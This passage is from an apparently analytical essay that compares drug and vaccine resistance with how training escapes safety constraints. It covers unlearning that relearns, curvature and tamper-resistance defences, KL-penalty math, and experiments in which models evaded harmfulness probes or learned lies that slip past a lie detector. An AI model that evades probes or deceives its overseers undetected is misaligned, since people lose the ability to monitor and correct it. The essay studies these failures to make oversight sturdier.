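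Rotations also show that a barrier on the straight line between two models is weak evidence that training can't get from one to the other. Rotating each pair of activations by 180 degrees reverses the sign of every activation. Halfway along the straight line between the original weights and the rotated ones, all the weights in both layers are zero, so the network computes nothing and the barrier is high. Yet a gradual rotation connects the same two models without changing the output. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* found something similar for two enzymes that differ at 163 positions. Random routes between them passed through sequences that a protein model scored as unlikely to work, but a search found routes that stayed about as plausible as the two enzymes.

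### Does removed knowledge stay removed?

The best evidence on weight distance comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. Unlearning often fails when the model is trained further. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found this in small image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on 50,000 photographs in ten classes, then tried to make them forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes.

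A classifier that had never seen the 500 pictures recognised slightly under half of them, so Siddiqui and colleagues treated that as the target. Several unlearning methods brought classifiers trained on the pictures down to that level. But when the researchers trained those classifiers for ten more passes through only the remaining photographs, their accuracy on the 500 returned to nearly 100%. The classifier that had never seen the pictures stayed at about 50%.

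One of the methods that failed, Circuit Breakers, resembles the constraints discussed here. It trains a model's representations of the unwanted examples to point away from their original directions. Afterwards the classifier recognised only about half of the pictures, but its weights had moved very little. Siddiqui and colleagues repeatedly found that methods that left the weights close to their original values gave way, while methods that moved them further generally held up better.

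Siddiqui and colleagues then deliberately changed distance and barriers. One new method added random noise to every weight and retrained the classifier on the photographs it was meant to keep. Another directly rewarded distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. A third raised the loss at the midpoint between the original model and the new one to create a barrier. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights less, and it resisted relearning less well than the two distance-based methods. They concluded that distance was the more reliable predictor.

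Because they changed the distance deliberately, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing methods. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, so some of the resistance may have come from general damage to the model. They also measured the distance back to the original weights, whereas the distance that matters for HIV is to the nearest resistant strain. Other weights that recognise the forgotten pictures may be much closer than the original ones.

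Rosati and colleagues are more sceptical about weight distance in large language models. They argue that a pretrained model's weights are already close to good weights for most tasks, and they cite earlier attempts to increase the distance that didn't work. But they retrained models directly on the kind of material the models were meant to have lost, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues retrained classifiers mostly or entirely on data the classifiers were meant to keep. Distance might protect against knowledge returning by accident but do little against training that aims to restore it. A penalty that rewards escape at every step is more like training that aims to restore the knowledge.

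### Curvature

How long training takes also depends on how sharply the loss bends. Consider a loss with one steep direction x and one shallow direction y:

loss = ½·(L·x² + c·y²), with L much larger than c

With a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ηL) and y by (1 − ηc). If η is greater than 2/L, x grows in magnitude with every step and training breaks down. A steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which slows progress in the shallow direction. With η = 1/L, covering 90% of the distance in y takes about 2.3·L/c steps, or about 2,300 steps if L is 1,000 times c.

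In a network, L is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Rosati and colleagues start from two standard results that combine it with the distance D to the weights that training is heading for. On any smooth loss, gradient descent brings the length of the gradient down to ε within about

(L·D)² / ε² steps

On a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients comes within ε of the lowest loss after about

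√(2L·D² / ε) − 1 steps

Doubling the distance quadruples the first number and roughly doubles the second. Doubling the curvature quadruples the first and raises the second by about 41%. However, both formulas give a sufficient number of steps, and training may need fewer. Higher curvature weakens the guarantee that training will be fast, but it doesn't prove that it will be slow.

To raise the curvature, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the factors by which a few layers stretch their inputs, and added layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs barely changed. They tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had unlearned hazardous biology. With a multiplier of 10,000, the model became worse at predicting text within about 10 steps of retraining, at all five learning rates they tried.

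They count that as success, since nobody gets a useful model out of it. But the method blocks all further training, so a developer couldn't apply it to a model that still had to learn. Smaller multipliers sometimes made relearning faster. With one training algorithm, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average time to relearn from 316 steps to 140.

Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who knows about the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger. For a model with 360 million parameters, this took between 4 and 10 times as many parameters, depending on the multiplier. That matters less to developers who train their own models and have no attacker. Their bigger problem is that the method raises the curvature for every kind of training, when they would want it high only in the directions that lead to escape. Rosati and colleagues suggest limiting the increase to those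 directions as future work.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method meant to increase a related quantity, the condition number, which is the ratio of a network's largest stretching factor to its smallest. This ratio tends to be higher in a newly initialised network than in a trained one, so the method repeatedly mixes random weights into the model. The mixing also moves the model away from its original weights, as the noise in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment did. If such a method delays relearning, we can't tell from the delay alone whether distance or curvature caused it.

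### Counting training steps

The most direct measure is the number of training steps before the behaviour returns. It needs no theory about weights, but it depends heavily on how the test is set up. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that safeguards built with its method, TAR, survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues tested TAR with a budget of 510 steps and counted how many it took for a model to score above 60% on questions about hazardous biology.

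At the smallest of five learning rates, the model protected by TAR improved only from 29.0% to 30.7% by the end of the budget. At the other four, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. An unmodified Llama model, which started at 48.2%, took between 10 and 93 steps. All the earlier safeguards that Rosati and colleagues tested failed for at least one learning rate. A model with filtered pretraining data took 126 steps at the largest learning rate, where the TAR model took 66.

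A step count therefore depends on the learning rate, data and target score of the test as well as on the safeguard. Designers would like to predict it, but measuring it requires running the training that the constraint was supposed to survive. The other three measures would be more useful if they could predict the step count.

### Which measure has predicted anything?

Weight distance has the best record of predicting how long a constraint lasts, but only for deleted training examples in small image classifiers, and only when later training doesn't aim to bring them back. Curvature can predict when fine-tuning will break down, which helps protect a released model from accidental retraining but not from a determined attacker. Barriers on the straight line were worse predictors than weight distance in the one direct comparison.

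None of these experiments trained a model against a probe. They also tested models after unlearning had finished, when nothing in the new training opposed the return of the old behaviour, whereas a training constraint stays on. For a penalty in the loss, the closest counterpart to a mutation count may be how far the activations have to move, which is 4.4/‖w‖ in the example above. A developer can calculate that distance before training starts, but it ignores how much the later layers have to adjust, and rotations suggest that the adjustment could be easy. For a penalty in the reward, a more natural distance is how improbable the escaping answers are under the reference model, since training has to sample them before it can reinforce them.

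## Does escape cost capability, and does the cost last?

An escape that lies close to the starting model may still raise the loss if hiding the behaviour makes the model worse at its task. Many resistance mutations have a similar drawback, because antibiotics usually attack molecules that a cell needs for growth. Biologists have often found that further evolution removes these fitness costs.

### Measuring the cost of resistance

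To measure a fitness cost, biologists grow a resistant strain and a susceptible one together without the drug and track their proportions. Hughes and Brandis (2013), in *Rifampicin Resistance*, stress that the strains should differ only in the resistance mutation, since any other difference could explain the result. Bacteria taken from patients rarely meet this condition, so researchers usually recreate the mutation in a laboratory strain.

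If the resistant strain has relative fitness w, each generation multiplies the ratio of resistant cells R to susceptible cells S by w:

R_t / S_t = (R_0 / S_0) · w^t

MacLean and Vogwill (2014) use this formula in *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* and put the average cost of a resistance mutation in a bacterial chromosome at about 20%, or w = 0.8. If 99% of the cells that survive treatment are resistant, their share falls to half in about 21 generations at w = 0.8 and about 113 generations at w = 0.96.

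The second value comes from tuberculosis. Rifampicin blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, and a single changed amino acid in that enzyme accounts for up to 70% of rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis in patients. Eckartt, Delbeau and colleagues labelled strains with DNA barcodes, grew them together without the drug and measured a relative fitness of 0.96 for this mutation (*Compensatory evolution in NusG improves fitness of drug-resistant M. tuberculosis*, 2024). The altered enzyme works more slowly and more often stops before it finishes copying.

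Other rifampicin-resistance mutations reduce fitness much more. Hughes and Brandis report relative fitness from about 0.2 up to no measurable difference, depending on the mutation, the strain and the test. Mutations that reduce fitness only slightly in the laboratory are generally also the most common in patients. A designer of constraints should therefore ask how much capability the least damaging escape sacrifices, since training may never keep the average escape.

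### How the cost disappears

Eckartt and colleagues also found one way tuberculosis bacteria recover. The protein NusG makes RNA polymerase pause, which further slows the already slow polymerase of resistant bacteria. Some resistant strains from patients have mutations that weaken this effect. When the researchers introduced these mutations into bacteria, fitness rose in resistant bacteria but not in susceptible ones, where the mutations may have done some harm.

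Many different mutations can compensate for the slower growth that resistance can cause. Hughes and Brandis describe an experiment with *Salmonella* that started from a rifampicin-resistance mutation that slowed growth. After 60 generations, about half of the faster-growing strains had a second mutation in the same gene as the first, and the others had one in either of two genes for other parts of the same enzyme. Each second mutation was enough to compensate for the slower growth, and almost none of them changed the level of resistance.

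It is less clear whether compensation helps resistant tuberculosis spread between people. Goig, Menardo and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of compensatory evolution in the emergence and transmission of rifampicin-resistant Mycobacterium*, analysed 1,168 genomes from Cape Town, of which 28% had compensatory mutations. Patients with these strains were more likely to infect others (adjusted odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.12). He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Limited contribution of compensatory mutations to MDR/RR-TB clustering in Hunan Province, China*, found compensatory mutations in 31% of 206 resistant strains but no sign that they helped the strains spread. Of the compensated strains, 25% belonged to a cluster of closely related infections, compared with 36% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

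The Cape Town study deserves more weight because it was larger, reconstructed who probably infected whom and adjusted for differences between patients. The clusters in the study by He and colleagues were mostly of two or three cases, which they acknowledge could hide a small effect. Different bacteria may also circulate in the two places. *The relative transmission fitness of multidrug-resistant Mycobacterium tuberculosis* (Loiseau, Windels and colleagues, 2023) found that in the country of Georgia, the most common rifampicin-resistance mutation was associated with much lower transmission in one lineage of the bacterium and only slightly lower transmission in another. In the second lineage, strains with compensatory mutations spread even better. If neural networks are similar in this respect, the capability lost through an escape in one model may be a poor guide to the loss in a model with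 different pretraining.

### Why stopping a drug may not restore susceptibility

If resistance puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, it should become less common when use of the drug falls, and sometimes it does. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply* (Pennings, Ogbunugafor and Hershberg, 2022) cites a ban on colistin in animal feed, after which the share of resistant *E. coli* fell from 19% to 5%. But a large cut in the use of another antibiotic, trimethoprim, had very little effect on resistance, probably because that resistance carried almost no disadvantage. In the laboratory evolution experiments reported in *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion*, bacteria frequently lost resistance to tetracycline but mostly kept resistance to aminoglycosides, a different class of antibiotics.

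Costly resistance can persist because there are usually more ways to compensate for a mutation than to reverse it. Pennings and colleagues simulated 10,000 bacteria with a resistance mutation that reduced fitness by 15%. One further mutation could reverse it, while any of 100 others could restore half of the lost fitness. When reversals arose only about once in 100 generations, compensated bacteria usually took over first. Bacteria with the reversal usually took over when mutations were more frequent, because they regained all the lost fitness. But if even one mutation could compensate fully, reversal became much less likely.

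MacLean and Vogwill point out that resistance almost always persists without the drug in laboratory experiments but usually declines in patients. Among children treated with amoxicillin, for example, resistance in the *Haemophilus* bacteria they carried returned to its earlier level within 12 weeks. MacLean and Vogwill attribute the difference to whether susceptible bacteria survive the treatment. Laboratory experiments start from a single resistant cell line, so susceptibility can return only through a reverse mutation, which would take about 10,000 generations to appear in a population of a million cells. In patients, some susceptible bacteria survive the drug and then outgrow the resistant ones. Tuberculosis may be an exception, because months of treatment probably kill all the susceptible bacteria.

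A model trained with a penalty in the loss is more like the laboratory experiments, because once it has escaped, no susceptible copy remains to compete with it unless the developer saved one. If the developer then removes the penalty, hoping that the old probe will work again, further training will restore the old activations only if doing so lowers the loss. It won't lower the loss if the later layers have already adapted to the new activations, as they do exactly in the two-layer rotation example. Restoring the old activations could even make the model worse, just as NusG mutations can harm susceptible bacteria.

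When the penalty is part of the reward, training may be more like treating a patient, because the model still produces some answers in which the probe detects the behaviour. Without the penalty, these answers could become common again if they earn more task reward than the answers that escape detection.

### Costs when several targets must change

Two studies from biology model how the fitness lost per mutation combines with the number of mutations an organism needs for resistance. *Computational Models of HIV-1 Resistance to Gene Therapy Elucidate Therapy Design Principles* (Aviran, Shah and colleagues, 2010) simulates a treatment that makes some of a patient's immune cells hard for HIV to infect. Each resistance mutation helps the virus infect these protected cells but reduces its ability to infect unprotected ones. A treatment succeeded if resistant virus stayed below half of the viral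 population for four years.

When each mutation reduced the virus's performance in unprotected cells by 5%, more than 90% of treatments succeeded only if full resistance required at least eight mutations. When each reduced it by 8%, six were enough. Making the protected cells ten times harder to infect had the same effect as raising that reduction from 5% to 8%. If the reductions multiply, full resistance lowers performance in unprotected cells by about 34% with eight mutations at 5% each, and by about 39% with six at 8% each.

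The reduction in fitness from resistance matters so much because the virus keeps reproducing in cells where resistance is useless. For a network, the counterpart might be training data on which the unwanted behaviour never comes up. A change that hides the behaviour but worsens predictions on this data raises the loss there without any offsetting benefit, so a larger share of ordinary data could put escape at a greater disadvantage. However, the HIV model leaves out compensatory mutations, and Aviran and colleagues note that evolution might well favour them in such a mixture of cells.

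The other model concerns gene drives, engineered pieces of DNA that cut a target site on the matching chromosome and copy themselves into it. A drive that disrupts female fertility could spread through a population of malaria mosquitoes and eliminate it. A chromosome resists if its target site has mutated so that the drive can't cut it, while the gene still works. If the drive has several target sites, all of them must mutate. Khatri and Burt (2022), in *A theory of resistance to multiplexed gene drive*, find that the probability of resistance in a population of size N is 1 − e^(−N/N*), where N* is the critical population size. For mutations that already exist when the drive is released,

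N* = σ^(m−1) / [ 4m · γ^(m−1) · u^m · ln(1 + s/(mσ)) ]

Here m is the number of target sites, σ is the fitness cost of one mutation before release, and u is the rate of suitable mutations per site. The constant s, about 0.5, is the advantage of resistance once the drive has spread. The constant γ, about 2, comes from fitting the formula to simulations.

With one site, σ appears only inside the logarithm, so raising the cost a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, makes the critical population only 2.2 times as large. The same change makes it about 240 times as large with two sites and about 26,000 times as large with three. Before release, selection against each mutation keeps its frequency at roughly u/σ. Fully resistant chromosomes arise from those that lack only one of the m mutations, which have a frequency of about (u/σ)^(m−1). Each additional site therefore adds another factor of σ.

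Khatri and Burt apply this to a population of a billion, roughly the effective size estimated for the main African malaria mosquito. In a pessimistic case where every mutation at a target site leaves the gene working, three sites are enough if each mutation reduces fitness by at least 0.01% and faulty repair of the cuts rarely produces resistant copies of the gene that still work. If each mutation reduces fitness by only 0.0001%, even four sites are too few.

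The effect disappears for mutations that arise after the drive's release. By the time they become useful, the drive has replaced most of the ordinary chromosomes, so a disadvantage against ordinary chromosomes hardly matters. For training, this supports only a narrow prediction, that the performance lost by escaping should matter most when training must escape several constraints together and partial escapes lower performance without lowering the penalty. An all-or-nothing penalty in the reward comes closest to these conditions. If the developer adds the penalties up instead, each evasion can spread whenever the penalty it avoids outweighs the performance it loses.

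A large combined loss of fitness may also disappear sooner. *Multidrug-resistant bacteria compensate for the epistasis between resistances* describes bacteria resistant to both rifampicin and streptomycin. By day 5 of a 22-day experiment, they had compensatory mutations with large benefits, and the ones the researchers tested did not measurably change resistance to either drug.

### Natural and imposed costs

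In a network, a natural cost arises when hiding the behaviour makes the model worse at its task. An imposed cost is a penalty the developer adds, most often the KL penalty. Training can remove a natural cost by finding a compensatory change, but it can't remove the KL penalty as long as the developer keeps the same reference model and penalty weight.

The effect of the KL penalty follows from a short calculation, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference model, R(y) its reward after any probe penalty, and β the weight of the KL penalty (κ in the example with a shared blind spot). Training should choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

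Σ π(y)·R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

while they sum to 1. To include that condition, we add ν·(Σ π(y) − 1), where ν is an unknown constant called a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β·[ log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1 ] + ν = 0

We can solve this for log π(y), which equals log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives

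π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·e^(R(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) confirms that this is the only maximum and notes that physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution.

Now suppose that escapes have a total probability ε under the reference model and earn Δ more reward than all other answers. Training multiplies their odds by e^(Δ/β), so they make up most of the answers when ε·e^(Δ/β) is greater than about 1, or

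β < Δ / ln(1/ε)

For Δ = 1 and ε = 10^-6, the threshold is 0.072. The share of answers that are escapes changes abruptly around it, from about 2% at β = 0.1 to 99.8% at β = 0.05. However, the formula describes the end point of perfect training, and a real run may never sample an answer with a one-in-a-million probability.

The threshold depends on the logarithm of ε, so making a single escape much rarer changes it only slightly. An escape with a probability of 10^-12 still takes over when β is below 0.036. At a fixed β, however, several independent constraints can make a large difference. If one answer in 100 would escape each of three constraints, one in a million would escape all three. At β = 0.2, about 60% of answers are escapes after training against one constraint, compared with about 0.015% after training against all three. A blind spot shared by all three would remove this benefit.

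### What a strong KL penalty also suppresses

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the KL penalty discourages answers the starting model is unlikely to give, whether they are good or bad. This becomes a problem when the starting model seldom behaves well.

Take an invented example in which the starting model gives an acceptable answer 1% of the time and escapes once in a million answers. In all other cases it misbehaves and the probe detects it. The behaviour earns a task reward of 1, an acceptable answer earns 0.5, and the probe penalty is 1. After the penalty, detected misbehaviour earns 0, acceptable answers 0.5 and escapes 1. The formula then gives these shares after training:

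| KL weight β | Detected misbehaviour | Acceptable answers | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.08 | 15% | 80% | 4% |
| 0.06 | 2% | 69% | 29% |
| 0.04 | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% |

At β = 0.2 the KL penalty prevents the escape but also most of the improvement. Only a fairly narrow range of β gives mostly acceptable answers. Increasing the probe penalty would reduce detected misbehaviour, but it wouldn't change the ratio of escapes to acceptable answers, since neither receives the penalty. That ratio would change if escaping itself lowered the task reward. If the reward fell from 1 to 0.5, acceptable answers would outnumber escapes by 10,000 to 1 at every β.

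Other work on reinforcement learning supports the point about tuning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pull of the reward and needs careful tuning to contain it. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested reference policies whose average action reached 60% of the best possible performance. As the researchers made these reference policies more certain of their actions, policies trained with a KL penalty towards them learned more slowly or failed to learn good behaviour.

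An imposed penalty can also wear off if each trained model becomes the reference for the next round, because each new reference lowers the penalty on escape. If the developer trains this way at β = 0.2, with Δ = 1, each round multiplies the odds of an escape by about 148. The first round would look safe, since an escape that starts in one in a million answers would reach only 0.015% of them, but it would reach 2% after the second round and 77% after the third.

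The KL penalty has another weakness when the loss includes the probe penalty, because it penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities but not in its activations. The model therefore incurs a KL penalty if it stops writing abuse, but not if it keeps writing the same abusive text with different activations. In this case, a KL penalty on prompts that elicit abuse could make escape more likely. Developers can avoid this by applying it only to unrelated prompts.

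### What escape has cost language models

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) arranged its KL penalty this way. In one experiment, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that no longer refused harmful requests. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then trained the model to lower the probe scores of its own answers, with gradients flowing through the probes. They applied the KL penalty only to ordinary, harmless exchanges.

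When the probes stayed fixed, the model soon escaped. Its activations moved to the side that the probes classified as harmless, but its answers to 100 test prompts remained highly harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmfulness fell substantially. Scores for general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions stayed roughly constant in both cases. Since neither escaping nor giving up the harmful behaviour reduced capability much on these tests, loss of capability created no clear pressure towards either during training.

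This is the most direct evidence so far against relying on escape to reduce capability naturally. But the KL penalty on ordinary exchanges was meant to preserve the model's abilities, so the experiment can't show how much escape would have reduced them without it. Three broad benchmarks may also miss a loss in some narrower skill.

In the toxicity experiment, Wehner and Fritz found that models learned to predict the training text about equally well with and without a probe penalty. But the training probes' accuracy dropped only slightly, which suggests that the models only partly evaded them, so the result doesn't show how much capability a full escape would sacrifice. When Elazar and Goldberg used ten adversaries, the network could no longer learn its main task. That suggests that the loss of capability can grow as constraints accumulate, although it doesn't show how much of the loss came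 from hiding information and how much from removing it.

There is even less evidence on whether a cost would last. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest. The researchers took models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them on harmless data for 200 more steps. In 22 of the 40 runs they tracked closely, the models became less likely to refuse, but probes fitted before this training could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Ordinary training can therefore change a behaviour while leaving the related representation readable, but no model in these runs was escaping a constraint.

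No published experiment seems to have taken a model that lost capability by escaping a probe, trained it further, and checked whether the capability returned while the probe still failed. Models that escaped fixed probes have so far lost little capability, so there was little to recover. Testing for compensatory change would first require a constraint that a model cannot escape without a measurable loss of capability.

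## Does limiting the search, or constraining early, prevent escape?

A constraint could also hold because training never finds an escape, even if a nearby one exists that loses no capability. Vaccines may work this way. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) point out that most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to penicillin only six years after the drug was introduced, and most other drugs have followed a similar course. Most human vaccines, by contrast, still protect people decades after their introduction. Smallpox disappeared without producing a strain that could spread between vaccinated people.

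### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Kennedy and Read argue that vaccines stay effective longer than drugs because they act earlier and against more targets. Many vaccines target viruses, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to antiviral drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval. Doctors usually prescribe a drug after symptoms appear, when the pathogen population may already be huge and varied, whereas a vaccine prepares the immune system to attack soon after infection. In rodents, vaccination against tuberculosis reduced the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. A drug also tends to block one step in one chemical pathway, while a vaccine prompts the immune system to attack many targets. After a tetanus booster, healthy people have about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs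 from person to person.

Timing and number of targets each affect how often resistance arises and how well it spreads:

| | Origin of resistance | Spread of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Acting early | The pathogen has less time to build up variants before the attack | The body clears most infections before they reach anyone else, so partial resistance brings little advantage |
| Attacking many targets | A variant must evade many antibodies at once, much as under combination therapy | A variant that evades one person's antibodies often meets different ones in the next person |

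In Kennedy and Read's mathematical model, the two together have a much stronger effect than either has alone.

The drug zidovudine attacks the same target whenever someone takes it, so it helps to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of targets. HIV routinely evolves resistance when patients with an established infection take zidovudine alone. But when healthcare workers took it just after exposure, it cut their risk of infection fivefold. Early use helps only if resistance is still rare. If resistant strains are already circulating, preventive treatment can help them spread. In a trial of two ways to vary antibiotics in intensive care, 28% of the patients carried resistant bacteria at the start, which Raymond gives as one reason the trial found little benefit.

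The vaccines that failed lacked at least one of the two advantages. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness, but the virus still multiplied in vaccinated birds and spread to others. The virus's evolution undermined two generations of vaccine. A vaccine for farmed salmon and trout failed against four separate lineages of the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri*. Each lineage had a different mutation in the pathway that builds the bacterium's flagella, and that single mutation defeated many of the immune system's attacks at once. One type of pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, escaped its vaccine by exchanging DNA with a type the vaccine didn't cover. Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and any one of several mutations can evade it.

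This pattern fits the argument well, but it comes from a few failures that Kennedy and Read explained afterwards. They acknowledge that researchers may have succeeded in making vaccines mainly against pathogens that change little. They also leave out influenza, which evolves around immunity with or without a vaccine, and cases where common, untargeted strains replaced the strains a vaccine targeted.

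### From mutation supply to exploration

The formula for the risk that a patient already carries resistant HIV can also be applied to exploration when the penalty is in the reward. If training samples N answers, and each has a probability ε of being an escape, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − e^(−N·ε)

A training run that samples 150,000 answers has a 14% chance of sampling an escape that occurs once in a million answers, and a 78% chance of sampling one that occurs once in 100,000. Sampling an escape once may not be enough for it to spread, because the policy gradient raises the probability of rare answers slowly.

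A penalty that quickly makes the behaviour rare also leaves fewer chances for an escape to arise, much as a vaccine does by keeping the pathogen population small. Suppose that 20% of the model's answers are lies and that one lie in 10,000 evades the detector. If the model keeps lying at that rate, 150,000 answers contain 30,000 lies, and the chance that at least one evades the detector is 95%. If the penalty reduces lying to 1% almost immediately, the same number of answers contains about 1,500 lies, and the chance falls to 14%. A weak penalty leaves lying common, much as the Marek's disease vaccines let the virus keep replicating and spreading.

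A developer can go further and train on a fixed set of answers, as in the preference runs of the toxicity experiment. Any escape that training directly rewards must then already be in the data, like resistance that exists before treatment. Limiting the number of samples does little against escape from a penalty in the loss, because that kind of escape doesn't depend on sampling.

### Training with a lie detector

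Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, compared training with and without this kind of exploration. They modelled a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a reassuring lie to an awkward truth unless something alerts them. Expensive labellers recognise lies but can't review everything, so a lie detector decides which answers they see.

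The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 exchanges, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one exchange, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fitted to 5% of the examples. Its only role in training was to help label the remaining data.

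An undetected lie had a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave turned these numbers into simulated choices between the two answers in each pair. If the deceptive answer has reward R_d and the truthful one R_t, the labeller prefers the lie with probability

e^(R_d) / ( e^(R_d) + e^(R_t) )

This gives 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected lie it gives 12%, although the paper states 5%.

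They then trained models on these choices in two ways. DPO trained directly on the fixed pairs. For group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, they first trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices. The language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. Each run sampled 150,000 answers. Both methods used the same labelled pairs and included a KL penalty. After training, GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers to new prompts were deceptive, and it agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

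GRPO produced either mostly honest or overwhelmingly deceptive models, depending on the share of lies that the detector caught. When the detector caught 95% of the lies in the data, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. The switch from honest to deceptive models came at a detection rate somewhere between 60% and 75%, though the paper is inconsistent about the figure. The deceptive models nearly always evaded the detector that had labelled their training data.

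Under DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of answers were deceptive. These models lied roughly as often as the labels favoured lying and showed little sign of choosing lies that the detector would miss.

### When lying pays

A short calculation suggests why exploration matters here. Let t be the share of lies that the detector catches. A model that lies without regard to the detector earns −1 with probability t and 2 with probability 1 − t, so its average reward is

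−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer always earns a reward of 1. Indiscriminate lying earns 2 − 3t on average, where t is the detection rate, so it beats telling the truth only if t is less than one third. At a detection rate of 57% it earns only 0.29, yet that GRPO run ended with 93% lies. The model must have learned to produce lies that were less likely to be detected.

The calculation simplifies what happened, because training used the labellers' choices and never the rewards themselves. If we use the choices instead, the average share of pairs in which the labeller prefers the lie is

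0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t

which falls below half once t is greater than about 38%. At 57%, the labels favoured the truth in about 62% of pairs. A reward model that couldn't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones would still have scored lies below truthful answers, so the conclusion is the same.

If a model can choose its lies, its incentive to lie depends on q, the share of the lies it actually learns to tell that the detector catches. Lying is a better strategy than honesty when q is below one third, regardless of t, the detection rate on ordinary lies in the original data. Even when t is 95%, the model can do better than honesty by telling only the kinds of lie that the detector misses.

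One possible explanation for the honest runs is that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. With about 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 95% of lies leaves about 2,900 undetected, compared with about 25,000 for one that catches 57%. Cundy and Gleave tested a stronger reward model, which they trained directly on the reward values. It recognised about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, but only about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Deception fell from about 90% to about 25% between those two detection rates. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change in recognition alone explains such a large drop.

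Still, the stronger reward model made escape easier. Training needed a detection rate of about 75% to produce honest models, up from about 60% with the ordinary reward model. A good detector may therefore not be enough, because larger reward models will probably learn from fewer examples. But larger models may also be easier to read. The detector's AUC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in deception across training runs with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

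Lowering the detector's alarm threshold raises the detection rate, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. In the main experiment, expensive labellers reviewed every flagged answer, so false alarms only added to the labelling cost. In preliminary runs, the researchers instead penalised every flagged answer without review, and deception began to rise again at detection rates above 90%. They suggest that the wrongly penalised truthful answers may have given the reward model extra information about how the detector works.

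### How much of the difference is exploration?

The contrast between GRPO and DPO fits the mutation-supply argument, but a shortage of undetected lies could hardly have been the obstacle in this experiment. If a tenth of the answers in a batch of 512 are lies and the detector misses 30% of them, a single batch already contains about 15 undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave propose that GRPO benefits from comparing several answers to the same prompt, because the comparison shows which features of a lie lead to a high score. DPO gets one pair per prompt, so the features that fool the detector are harder to separate from the rest of the answer.

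The two methods differ in more than exploration. GRPO, for instance, relies on a separate reward model whose errors a language model can exploit. A cleaner test would keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the number of answers it samples.

Before any of this training, the Llama model gave deceptive answers to 22% of the prompts. DPO's low rates therefore also partly reflect that the model was mostly honest to begin with and stayed that way. Cundy and Gleave warn that results may differ for a starting model that has not already been trained to be honest.

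The KL penalty had the effect its formula predicts. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a penalty weight below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a stronger penalty brought deception towards zero. At a weight of 0.001, every answer followed the same odd template, which began with a bracketed note about responding with caution and then "Initial reports suggest". The strength of the penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference for DPO.

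Some of the escapes were also less complete than the detection figures suggest. Many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. Lowering the threshold afterwards would catch many of these lies but also cause more false alarms.

### What less exploration costs

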